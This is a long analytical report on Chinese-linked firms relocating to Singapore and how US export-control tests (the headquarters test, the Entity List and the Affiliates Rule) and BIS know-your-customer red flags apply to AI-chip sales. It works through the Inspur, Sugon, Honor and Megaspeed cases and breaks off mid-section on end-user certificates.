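Analysts and journalists often call the move abroad "Singapore-washing", but they use the term differently. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) uses it for Chinese-founded companies that want a more global identity. In Asia Times it means moving part of the corporate structure while the operations and intellectual property stay in China. Only The Straits Times' *S'pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position* implies that anyone is hiding something, since it applies the term to companies that mask their Chinese links or route business through Singapore.

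Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a similar distinction on 21 November 2026. He welcomed Chinese companies that bring technology and jobs, but said that abusing Singapore's position to get round US export controls was a "real concern".

No official count of these companies exists. Asia Sentinel's *Singapore Begins To Pay The Price for 'China Cuckooing'* cites a 2022 Financial Times report that at least 500 Chinese firms had moved their legal home to Singapore or registered there.

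Most reasons for moving a company to Singapore probably have nothing to do with chips. The US tariff on goods from Singapore was 10% in December 2025, and Singapore has 28 free trade agreements, according to Malay Mail's *'Singapore washing'* (2025), a Reuters report. Fortune (2026) also cites access to global capital, and Semafor mentions quick visas and, for many crypto founders, escape from crackdowns at home. Western companies such as Apple and Pfizer have long registered abroad too, often to pay less tax.

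A split from a Chinese parent can also have a business reason. DayOne, a data-centre operator, separated from China's GDS. Its chief executive said DayOne had always planned the split because the two companies work under different regulators. Shandong Boan, a Chinese biotechnology company, uses its Singapore subsidiary to fund its American business. Its chief operating officer told Reuters that US authorities might eventually connect the two.

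But Reuters also lists access to restricted American technology among Singapore's attractions, so a supplier can't assume that a company moved there for an innocent reason. It can ask why the company moved and check whether its business fits the answer. A company that moved because of tariffs should be exporting goods, and one that moved to find foreign investors should be able to name some.

China may still claim jurisdiction over a company that has moved abroad. In April 2026 it blocked the US technology company Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up that had moved to Singapore the year before. China bases such claims on where a company's assets and operations began, according to The Straits Times' *When Singapore-based firms clash with Chinese regulators*. A checker can therefore also ask whether the company needed a Chinese regulator's permission to move, sell itself or list its shares.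 Needing permission would not make the company Chinese under US chip rules, but it would show that its tie to China was more than historical.

### How to tell a real sale from a nominal one

A real sale and a nominal one can leave identical entries in a share register, so a supplier has to look at what the buyer and seller did before and after the transfer to tell them apart.

A buyer who pays far less than a business is worth may be holding it for the seller. 7Road appears to have sold its Singapore unit for about book value, but that might be a fair price for a company that did very little. A high price doesn't prove that the business is separate from its seller unless the buyer raised the money independently.

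The seller can still exert pressure without owning a share if it lent the buyer the purchase price, guarantees the buyer's debts or pays for the new company's hardware. Loan agreements and bank records are better evidence of whether such ties exist than a signed declaration of independence.

Employees normally stay with a business when it is sold, so unchanged staff are only weak evidence of a continuing link to the former owner. Stronger evidence includes people who work for both companies after the sale and executives who keep shares or bonuses tied to their old employer.

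The supplier should find out who can appoint directors, approve a large order and sign on the bank account. A small shareholder can have all of these powers under a partnership agreement or a side contract.

A newly separated company may need its former parent's software, factory or brand for a while. The supplier should ask when those contracts end and whether the two companies charge each other market prices. If the former parent is also the main customer, the sale may have barely changed who benefits from the chips.

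A reseller's financing and decision-making deserve the most weight, because they show who could control the hardware after delivery. They are also the hardest to establish from public records, as three better-known Chinese cases show.

### Inspur and Aivres

Inspur is one of the world's largest server makers, and China's Shandong province owns a majority of it. The United States put Inspur Group on the Entity List on 2 March 2023, accusing it of acquiring US technology to support China's military modernisation. Soon afterwards, the sign outside its Silicon Valley office changed to Aivres, the name of a new US subsidiary. A New York Times investigation from September 2026, which appeared in The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, covers what happened next.

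Within days of the listing, Inspur registered its main business at another building in Jinan. A security guard there told a Times reporter that few people worked in the building and that Inspur was really based at the industrial park down the street. In California, Aivres had the same servers, employees and offices as Inspur, according to Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of Nvidia equipment and computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Megaspeed was one of the recipients.

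No sale took place in this case, so the tests of a real sale hardly apply. An ownership search would have found Inspur immediately, so only a supplier that stopped at a name search could have missed it. It is harder to establish whom Aivres was buying for, which matters because US law bars any company from buying restricted American products on behalf of a listed one. Federal officials have begun looking into Aivres's business. Inspur and Aivres did not respond to the Times.

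BIS added six more Inspur companies to the list on 25 March 2025, but not Aivres. Asia Times noted in September 2026 that it was still missing. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reported that the next seven companies added, on 23 November, were all in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, so Aivres remained unlisted. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Urge US Agencies to Rein In Huawei's American Unit* (2026) reported that lawmakers had complained of a similar gap at Futurewei, the US unit of the Chinese technology company Huawei, and asked the government in March 2026 to put it under Huawei's restrictions.

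Maginfra, a Chinese server supplier owned by the Jinan local government, registered in February 2025, the month before BIS listed the six Inspur companies. It has no formal direct link to Inspur, but its address is down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and former Inspur employees filed many of its patents. William George of ImportGenius, the data firm that analysed the trade records, sees a state-sponsored network for getting round export controls. The US government still approved a licence in 2026 for Maginfra to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. It is not public whether officials knew of the apparent ties at the time.

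### Sugon and Nettrix

Nettrix began in December 2019, six months after the United States listed Sugon for building supercomputers used by the Chinese military. Its founder, Qin Xiaoning, had been a Sugon vice-president and brought about 200 former Sugon employees with her. By the end of 2022 Nettrix had more than a hundred supplier partnerships, including ones with Intel and Nvidia, and in 2023 it was China's third-largest supplier of servers with graphics processors.

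Sugon told investors in February 2024 that it did business with Nettrix but had no shareholding relationship with it. That may well be true, although Nettrix has never publicly named its shareholders. The personal ties are better documented. Qin and two Sugon leaders, Li Jun and Nie Hua, were partners in an investment vehicle that held 12.86% of Hygon, according to Hygon's 2022 prospectus. Sugon also featured Nettrix and Suma in a 2021 marketing brochure. Nettrix and Suma have the same address in their Entity List entries, 88 Nansong Road in Kunshan.

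Nettrix denied helping Sugon get round sanctions and said its sales broke no rules. Sugon said it had laid off hundreds of employees after it was listed, which could innocently explain why so many were free to join a new firm. That explanation is less convincing for Qin, who was still running a Sugon division just before she founded Nettrix.

BIS added Nettrix and Suma to the Entity List on 25 March 2025 for their part in Chinese supercomputer projects and for providing "significant manufacturing capabilities" to Sugon, which has been listed since 2019. No removal of any of the three is known. For more than five years before its listing, a name search on Nettrix would have found nothing, and the October 2022 date test would also have missed it. Comparing its founding date with the date its founders' former employer was listed would have flagged Nettrix from its first day.

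### Huawei and Honor

Huawei's sale of its Honor phone business was much more open. Huawei went on the Entity List in 2019 and said in 2020 that it was selling because it could no longer buy the components Honor needed. Two investors tied to the Shenzhen city government formed a company called Shenzhen Zhixin on 27 September that year, and Huawei announced on 17 November that it was selling Honor to the new company. Yicai Global's *Chinese Phone Maker Honor to Go Public at Right Time, Report Says* gives the price as 100 billion yuan, roughly the $15 billion rumoured at the time.

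When Huawei sold Honor, the brand took its research, supply chain and 7,000 employees with it, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Huawei to Sell Mid-Range Phone Brand 'Honor'... Shedding a Quarter of Shipments*. George Zhao, who had run Honor inside Huawei, stayed on as chief executive. Huawei said it would hold no shares in the new company and take no part in its decisions. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, called the sale a "divorce" and urged Honor to compete.

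Honor's buyers described the purchase as a market-driven rescue by more than 30 of the company's dealers and agents. *Huawei, HONOR, and China's Evolving State Capitalist Tool Kit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state played a larger role. One Shenzhen state-owned firm held between 0.1% and 0.25% of three of the investors but was managing partner of two of them. A search that ignored holdings below a threshold such as 10% would have missed that firm. Honor has denied receiving unusual support from the Shenzhen government since January 2021, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Phone Maker Honor to File for IPO in Due Course*.

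US officials disagreed about what the sale meant. House Republicans asked for Honor's listing in August 2021, in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2021). *Former Huawei smartphone unit faces a blacklist* (2021), a Washington Post report published in Cape Argus, describes a later split among career staff, with those at the Pentagon and the Energy Department in favor of listing Honor and those at Commerce and State against. Some experts told the Post that being a former Huawei unit was not reason enough without evidence that Honor was passing chips to Huawei or that Huawei was paying for Honor's purchases. Three senators also asked for the listing in October, in a letter from the Office of Senator Rubio (2021) that pointed to Zhao and the other staff who had moved from Huawei to Honor.

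That is a sensible standard for deciding whether Honor had left Huawei, and nobody has publicly met it. Shenzhen Zhixin was still Honor's largest shareholder in June 2025, with 49.55%, according to Jiemian's *Honor moves closer to IPO with listing counseling record filed*, and state-owned telecoms companies were also shareholders by then. Li Jian has since replaced Zhao. Yicai Global's *Honor Waits for Right Time to Launch Sub-Brand* reported that in November 2026, after Huawei launched a new phone sub-brand, Li said Honor was considering one too. On this evidence, Honor probably did separate from Huawei, but it went from a private owner to one controlled by a city government.

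Honor does not appear to be on the Entity List. The 2021 campaign led to no known listing, and the November 2026 additions did not include it. That helps a supplier of phone components, whose main worry was Huawei. A supplier of AI chips would still need a licence to sell to Honor, because the company is headquartered in Shenzhen.

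## When does US law still treat a relocated company as Chinese?

US law may still restrict what suppliers send a company after it leaves China or its Chinese parent sells it. Restrictions can apply if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, or if BIS has put the company on the Entity List by name. If a suspended rule returns in January 2027, a company could also come under the restrictions on its Entity List owners if they own enough of it.

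| Test | What brings a company under it | What needs a licence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters test | Its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, is in China, Macau or another D:5 country | Advanced computing items | In force since 17 November 2023 |
| Entity List | BIS has listed it by name | Whatever its entry specifies (for Megaspeed, every item subject to the EAR) | In force |
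| Affiliates Rule | Listed companies own 50% or more of it | Whatever its listed owners need a licence for | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

None of these tests depends on where a company began. A company with Chinese founders, engineers and customers could pass all three, while one that has never employed anyone in China could fail the headquarters test because its parent is headquartered there.

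### Where is a company "headquartered"?

The headquarters test began as section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. In 2024, that section required a licence from BIS to send AI chips and servers to an entity "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a D:5 country. BIS gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China with premises elsewhere. Exports to many destinations already needed a licence regardless of the buyer, so the test mattered most for countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, where no such requirement then applied.

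Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, needs a licence because of its ultimate parent. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* describes Apex as headquartered in Singapore, so its own location would not trigger the requirement. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* traces its ownership through one Cayman Islands company to another, Alibaba Group Holding, which runs its business from China.

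That result holds only if "headquartered" means something other than "registered", and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not explained what it means. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) uses the word repeatedly without defining it. The May 2026 guidance doesn't define it either, and the EAR do not appear to.

A company's headquarters could mean the place where it is registered, the head office it declares, or the place where its senior managers run it. Registration is the easiest to check, but using it would exempt Alibaba and 7Road, both Cayman companies, and so defeat the rule. A declared head office is nearly as easy to check, but a company can change it by filing little more than a form. The place where senior managers work best fits the rule's purpose but is the hardest to establish, and a company whose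 directors live in several countries may not have one clear answer. A cautious supplier would assume it needs a licence if either the declared head office or the senior managers are in China.

### What happens when the buyer is a person

If an individual buys a Singapore subsidiary from its Chinese parent through a holding company, the holding company becomes the ultimate parent, and the location of its headquarters counts toward whether US law treats the subsidiary as Chinese. If the individual holds the shares directly, the subsidiary has no parent company, and only its own headquarters counts.

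The buyer's nationality and home address are not part of the test in either case. A Chinese citizen could own all of a Singapore company without bringing it under the headquarters test, as long as the company was actually run from Singapore. If the owner ran it from a flat in Shanghai, the company's own headquarters would arguably be there.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises sellers to trace ultimate beneficial owners. This goes further than the rule's wording requires, since the test concerns parent companies and not people, but it is still good advice because a seller who stops at the registered shareholder will miss a parent company that holds its shares through a nominee.

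The May 2026 guidance also doesn't specify how large a shareholding makes a company a "parent". A 100% owner qualifies, but a 40% owner that appoints most of the board is a harder case. The guidance mentions neither a waiting period after a sale nor the sale price. As it is worded, a subsidiary could stop being treated as Chinese the day after a genuine sale.

In its November 2026 rule on data centres, BIS expects customer checks to cover "direct or indirect ownership or control", to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review. However, that wording applies to companies renting computing power and does not amend the headquarters test.

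### A year of doubt about whether the test applied

Between May 2025 and May 2026, sellers had some reason to think the test had lapsed. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section of the EAR for the more powerful category of chips, and it was unclear whether BIS's promise not to enforce that rule also covered the older test inside it.

BIS said in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that its promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, because the test that applies to them predated the rule. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that on 12 May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect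 until BIS submitted it to Congress. They expect the finding to have little practical effect because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

The guidance also pointed sellers to the procedure for reporting their own violations. In Mondaq (2026), a law firm said this might signal closer enforcement and that companies should review past sales based on a looser reading of the rules.

BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had. Rosenbaum and Levitt noted that it did not define the phrase. A relocated company might have relied on this permission to keep its servers running, but it could not have used it to buy more chips.

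BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. On the same day, advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil began to need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Proof that it is not Chinese is therefore no longer enough to exempt a Singapore buyer from a licence application.

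### How the Entity List works

BIS created the Entity List in February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation and has since widened its purpose. A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides by majority vote which parties to add. It needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Removing a party requires a unanimous vote. BIS set out these procedures in the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025).

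A listing applies to a particular legal entity, so a listed company that changes its name or owner is still listed. Its entry may include aliases and addresses to help sellers recognise it. The listing also covers the company's branches, even if they trade under another name. A subsidiary that is a separate legal entity is covered only if BIS lists it too, a rule lawyers call the "legally distinct" standard.

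The standard can leave out a listed company's offices in other countries. In an example from BIS, a company's listing under China did not cover its sales office in Malaysia unless BIS had listed the office separately or the seller had information that the goods were meant for the company in China. BIS closed this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, but the rule's suspension appears to have reopened it.

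Listing companies one at a time is slow. BIS added the six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, two years after their parent, as part of a batch of about 80 companies, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. BIS has acknowledged that listed companies can set up new ones faster than it can list them.

Some entries are just addresses. BIS uses these for premises it associates with a lot of diversion, such as the offices of certain company-secretary firms, and a sale to anyone operating there needs a licence. An address listed in a company's own entry does not restrict other businesses there. If Swiftdata's entry includes its former registered address, an address search would flag the interior design firm there, but the firm would not be restricted.

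### The listing of Megaspeed

The rule that BIS filed on 23 November 2026 has seven entries. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) gives them by country:

- In Singapore, BIS listed Megaspeed International, its owner Swiftdata, and Apex.
- In Malaysia, it listed Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International.
- In Thailand, it listed Megaspeed (Thailand).

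BIS listed "7Road International" as an alias for both the Singapore company and the Thai company. The Singapore company used that name until March 2023, so a supplier with an old contract or invoice under that name will now get a match. It is less clear why the Thai company has the same alias.

The name PT Megaspeed International could refer to an Indonesian or a Malaysian unit. "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company, and Megaspeed has an Indonesian unit, but BIS put the entry under Malaysia. The Straits Times also describes the company as a Malaysian subsidiary. A supplier dealing with either unit should ask BIS which one it meant and hold the order until it knows.

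Any item subject to the EAR now needs a licence if one of the seven is a party to the transaction. That includes ordinary US laptops and network cables as well as AI chips. BIS will review applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it will refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

Bot Mutiny reports that BIS's stated reason for listing the seven companies was a "significant risk" that they were, or would become, involved in diverting AI chips and servers. BIS did not claim that diversion had been proved. The Straits Times quotes a stronger BIS statement, that the US government had determined the companies "to be acting contrary to" US interests, but that wording is close to the general standard for the list rather than the specific reason for these seven. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but Bot Mutiny found no report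 of charges.

### Alibaba's objection

Alibaba called the addition of Apex "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". Even if that is true, BIS needed only a significant risk that Apex would become involved in diversion. BIS has not published the facts behind its decision, so Alibaba has little to rebut and outsiders cannot judge who is right. Hindustan Times reported that the specific findings behind the listing, which may be the first of any Alibaba unit, were unclear.

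One possible concern is Apex's claim on Megaspeed's hardware. The Straits Times found that Speedmatrix had pledged IT and network equipment to Apex under an agreement of 18 June 2024, as security for its obligations. If Speedmatrix had defaulted, Apex might have been able to take over machines it could not have bought without a licence. BIS has not given this as a reason, and such pledges are common in finance. Apex would also have needed a licence for the transfer, so the pledge alone doesn't show that anyone planned to break the rules.

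Alibaba said it would "seek all legal avenues". One is a written request to remove Apex from the list, which the committee that runs the list would have to approve unanimously. The listing does not cover Alibaba. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Apex obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba, so the listing may still affect the parent company.

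### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was in force for six weeks. It extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company that was at least 50% owned, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate", by companies on the list. A supplier had to add up the stakes in its customer held by companies on the list and by other companies the rule covered. If the total reached 50%, the supplier had to treat the customer as if it were on the list.

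| Who owns the customer | Share that counts | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed companies hold 30% and 25% | 30 + 25 = 55% | Yes |
| One listed company holds 49% | 49% | No, but this is a red flag |
| A listed company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the customer | 50% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 40% of a holding company, which owns all of the customer | 0% | No, but this is a red flag |
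| A listed company has sold its whole stake to an unlisted individual | 0% | No |

The two listed companies hold 30% and 25% of the customer, so neither has a majority, and they need not be working together. If BIS treats one owner more strictly than the other, the stricter terms apply to the customer.

A listed shareholder's 49% stake is one point below the 50% threshold, but a second listed shareholder with 1% would bring the total to 50%. Below the threshold, BIS still advises caution where a listed company has a large minority stake in the customer or shares directors with it, and the committee can list such a customer by name. BIS also asked for comments on whether 50% was too high.

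The rule does not multiply percentages along a chain of ownership, so its results may be surprising. In the third example, the listed company's economic interest in the customer is only 60% of 50%, or 30%. The rule still applies, because a listed company owns more than half of the holding company, so the holding company's entire 50% stake counts. In the fourth example, the economic interest is larger, at 40%, but the holding company falls below the threshold and none of its stake counts. In BIS's own example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a company that owns half of another, and the rule covers both of the companies below them. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) notes that the Treasury counts ownership the same way.

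Under this method, the obvious workaround for a listed group is to hold 49% at the top of an ownership chain and have a friendly investor hold the rest. A supplier that checked only the percentages would find no reason to flag the companies further down the chain.

When a listed company sells its entire stake in a subsidiary, its share falls to zero at once. The rule sets no minimum price or waiting period. But if BIS has listed the subsidiary by name, the sale doesn't remove it from the list, and a supplier must still check that its goods are not destined for the former owner. The sale also has to be real. BIS enforces the rule by strict liability, so a supplier can be liable even if it did not know who owned the customer. If the buyer was a nominee and the listed company still owned the shares, the supplier could have broken the rule even though its check found a share of zero.

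BIS expected the rule to add only 245 licence applications a year, although Winston & Strawn estimated that it covered many thousands more companies. Both estimates could be right if most sellers would drop a newly covered customer instead of applying for a licence.

### Why the rule is suspended

The White House announced the suspension on 1 November 2025, after talks with China, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). In return, Beijing suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earths, minerals that many electronics makers need, according to Crowell & Moring.

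The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 without giving a substantive reason, but the two governments had extended their trade truce to the same date. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, so it will return unless BIS acts again. A supplier signing a contract in December for delivery in February cannot know which standard will apply when it ships.

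In the meantime, BIS can still list subsidiaries individually, as JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* noted in 2025. BIS did this with Megaspeed's group in November 2026.

### Does Red Flag 29 still apply?

The Affiliates Rule added a 29th red flag to BIS's published list. It applies when a seller knows that a customer has at least one listed owner. The seller must then find out what percentage the listed owners hold. If it can't, it must get whatever licence those owners would need, unless an exception applies. The percentage may be impossible for a seller to establish when the customer has an offshore parent.

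Crowell & Moring told clients in November 2026 that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues "regardless of the suspension". *Not Your Usual Monday* (Maberry, Dombek and colleagues, 2025), written by lawyers at another firm, said the EAR had gone back to the "legally distinct" standard, but it was describing the suspension as a whole.

Red Flag 29 is suspended until 10 January 2027, contrary to Crowell & Moring's reading. It is an amendment to part 732 of the regulations. In the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), BIS stayed the rule's amendments to part 732 and four other parts, and explained that it was suspending "all changes" the rule had made. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) lists part 732 again.

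Crowell & Moring's claim that record-keeping duties continue is better supported, because these duties come from part 762, which the Affiliates Rule did not amend. The older red flags also remain. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* reports that BIS has cautioned sellers to make sure an unlisted subsidiary will not pass goods to its listed parent. So a seller that knows a buyer has a listed shareholder but can't find out how large the stake is does not need a licence for that reason alone, though it must resolve any sign that the shareholder will get the goods.

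### The Treasury's 50% rule

BIS modelled the Affiliates Rule on an older rule from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which keeps a separate list of people and companies under financial sanctions. OFAC treats any company at least 50% owned by those on the list as sanctioned too. Like the Affiliates Rule, OFAC's rule adds up stakes and follows chains of ownership. It is not part of the trade truce and has applied throughout the suspension.

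OFAC's sanctions generally freeze the target's property and prohibit Americans from dealing with the target at all, including paying it. A BIS listing restricts only goods, software and technology subject to the EAR, but it also applies to sellers with no American connection.

A supplier that already screens for OFAC's rule will have much of the ownership data it needs for the Affiliates Rule, but it has to check that data against a different list. Screening against the Treasury's list won't catch companies that only BIS has listed. Megaspeed is probably one of them, since it is under no known Treasury sanctions.

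### Megaspeed under the three tests

Megaspeed's result depends on the date as well as the owner.

| Period | Company at the top | Headquarters test | Entity List | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until March 2023 | 7Road Holdings | Not yet in force | Not listed | Did not exist |
| March to November 2023 | Huang Le Limited | Not yet in force | Not listed | Did not exist |
| November 2023 to 22 November 2026 | Swiftdata | Depends on where Swiftdata and Megaspeed had their headquarters | Not listed | No known listed owner |
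| Since 23 November 2026 | Swiftdata | Depends on the same facts | Listed | Suspended, and Megaspeed is already listed by name |

7Road's sale of Megaspeed affected only the headquarters test. If 7Road had kept Megaspeed, the company's ultimate parent from 17 November 2023 would have been a group that ran its business in mainland China. Megaspeed would then have needed a licence for its chips under any reading of "headquartered" that also covers Alibaba.

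Under Swiftdata, whether Megaspeed needed a licence depends on the meaning of "headquarters", which the rules don't define. Both companies are registered in Singapore, and if that is enough, neither needed a licence. If headquarters means the place where senior managers work, Swiftdata's may be in Shanghai, where reports place Tan Yong Pong, its one director and only known staff member. In that case, Megaspeed could have needed a licence for every advanced chip it bought after the test took effect. BIS has not publicly made that argument, and its reason for the listing was the risk of diversion. A supplier that was unsure in 2024 could have applied for a licence or asked BIS for an advisory opinion.

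7Road's name appears on the Entity List only as part of the alias that BIS gives for the Singapore and Thai Megaspeed companies. 7Road Holdings, the games company, is not among the seven companies that BIS listed, and no earlier listing of it is known. A screening program may match the two names, but a match would not mean that BIS has listed 7Road Holdings. The Affiliates Rule therefore would not have applied to Megaspeed even if 7Road still owned all of it, because the rule does not count ownership by an unlisted Chinese parent.

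The Affiliates Rule matters more for the rest of Megaspeed's group. Its Australian affiliate is not on the list, and neither is its Indonesian unit, unless that is the company BIS meant by PT Megaspeed International. For now, each is legally distinct from the listed companies. If the rule returns in January, it will cover any affiliate that is at least half owned by Swiftdata, Megaspeed or the other listed companies, except the American one, because the rule applies only to foreign companies. MSFusion denies that Megaspeed holds any of its shares, but it is restricted either way because BIS listed it by name.

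Tan himself is not on the Entity List. If he set up another company and held its shares directly, neither the list nor the Affiliates Rule would automatically apply to it, and a supplier would find the connection only by searching for his name.

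## What must a seller check before it ships?

Whether a chip sale needs a licence often depends on facts that only the buyer has, such as who owns the company and where its managers work. A seller doesn't have to discover all of these facts, but it is responsible for what it knew, and the law defines knowledge broadly.

### What counts as knowing

Under the EAR, a seller has knowledge of something if it is certain of it or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", according to the definition BIS publishes. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning others. In the regulations, "reason to know" and "reason to believe" mean the same as "knowledge".

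If a buyer tells the seller that the servers are going to Shenzhen, the seller knows where they are going. If the buyer names Malaysia but asks for technical support in Shenzhen, and the seller ships without asking why, BIS could argue that the seller was aware of a high probability that the servers were going to Shenzhen. If the buyer names Malaysia and nothing the seller sees contradicts it, the seller probably lacks knowledge, even if the servers later turn up in Shenzhen.

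The definition puts no figure on "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed the clearer test of whether a reasonable person in the seller's position would think the fact "more likely than not". BIS argued that this would change little, because companies already treated anything more likely than not as highly probable. The proposal would also have protected sellers who reported a red flag to BIS before shipping and explained how they had resolved it. Today's definition keeps the older wording, and the current guidance offers no such protection. The 2004 test is still a sensible rule of thumb, since a seller that thinks diversion more likely than not has no good reason to ship.

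### The steps in BIS's guidance

The basic instructions for sellers are in BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an appendix to the EAR that contains both KYC guidance and a list of red flags. It sets out six steps:

1. Look for red flags, meaning anything abnormal that suggests the wrong user, use or destination.
2. If there are any, ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination.
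3. Do not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach the company.
4. Make sure employees know how to handle red flags and that senior staff hear about them.
5. Look at everything again after the inquiry and decide whether the red flags have an explanation.
6. If concerns remain, either refrain from the sale or give BIS the facts, usually in a licence application, and wait.

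Under the second step, a seller can rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to verify it, as long as there are no red flags and no other part of the EAR requires a check. If there is a red flag, the seller cannot rely on the customer's statements until it has an explanation.

BIS's example of self-blinding is a company that has its sales staff tell customers not to discuss the real end use. For a chip seller, the equivalent might be an order form that omits questions about tenants because the sales team expects unwelcome answers. Such a policy would not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor.

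The fourth step matters because BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole company. If a sales representative hears that the servers are really for a firm in Beijing, BIS may treat the company as knowing it too, even if nobody told the compliance department.

### Red flags that fit a restructured buyer

The general list of red flags had 12 entries in 2004 and 29 by late 2025, although BIS has suspended the last one. Many describe unusual buying behavior, such as offering cash for something that buyers normally finance, turning down routine installation, or giving a freight forwarder as the final destination.

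Two red flags closely fit restructured companies. Red Flag 24 covers a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List, particularly if the seller used to supply the listed company with similar items. Red Flag 25 covers a new customer that orders something the seller designed or modified for a customer that has since been listed. In both cases, BIS is concerned that the new customer has taken over the listed company's work.

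Nettrix, which a former Sugon vice-president founded after Sugon was listed, is close to what Red Flag 24 describes. Megaspeed before November 2026 is not, because its former parent, 7Road, is not known to have ever been on the list. The red flag also doesn't cover any other business unit sold by an unlisted Chinese company.

### The May 2025 guidance on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security added eleven red flags for AI chips on 13 May 2025 and recommended seven actions for sellers. The actions apply to dealings with new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, a list of traditional US export-control partners.

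| What it tests | Red flags | Recommended actions |
|---|---|---|
| History | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or received some and then many more afterwards | Check the date of incorporation |
| Ownership | The seller cannot find out where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Trace the owners and look for a headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 country |
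| Address | The customer gives only a home address for an order too big for personal use; the delivery or installation address is unknown; the address matches or resembles that of a blacklisted party; the end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company; the purchaser is in a country that already needs a licence | None specific to addresses |
| Business purpose | The company has little or no online presence, or its English website differs suspiciously from its other versions; the consignee is a bank, mail centre, logistics firm or similar business with no need for many AI chips | Compare the order with the customer's line of business; get an end-user certificate |
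| Data-centre capacity | The data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space | Get a written attestation from the data centre; check whether it can run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers |
| Customers' customers | A cloud provider does not or cannot confirm that its users have no headquarters in China | Have the certificate cover AI training for Chinese companies |

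One of BIS's eleven red flags appears in two rows because it covers both an unknown delivery address and an unknown parent. The remaining action is to tell customers, before doing business with them, that the chips are subject to the EAR and need a licence for certain countries. This makes it harder for a buyer to plead ignorance later, though it doesn't check anything about the buyer.

*Trade Compliance Flash*, an alert from the US law firm Miller & Chevalier, notes that many of these red flags will be familiar to chip makers and distributors, because BIS issued similar guidance about chips diverted to Russia and Iran. Shell companies of every kind use virtual offices and have thin websites. The red flags about purchases since 2022 and data-centre capacity are specific to AI.

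The flags based on a buyer's history are the least useful for deciding whether to make a sale. One covers buyers that received no advanced chips before October 2022, which includes any cloud provider that entered the business during the AI boom. The other covers buyers that have bought far more since then, which includes most older providers. Together they cover nearly every growing company in the industry, so a seller can use them to decide which buyers to examine more closely, but not which to refuse.

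The data-centre flag is much better at separating honest buyers from smugglers. An honest cloud provider needs data-centre space for its servers and can easily prove it has some, while a buyer that plans to send the servers elsewhere may not have rented any. A patient smuggler could still rent space for show.

None of the eleven mentions a change of name or owner. A seller would find such a change only if it traced ownership and looked at past owners as well as present ones.

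### What the buyer and the data centre should sign

An end-user certificate is a signed statement by the customer about who will use the goods and what for. BIS suggests that it include:

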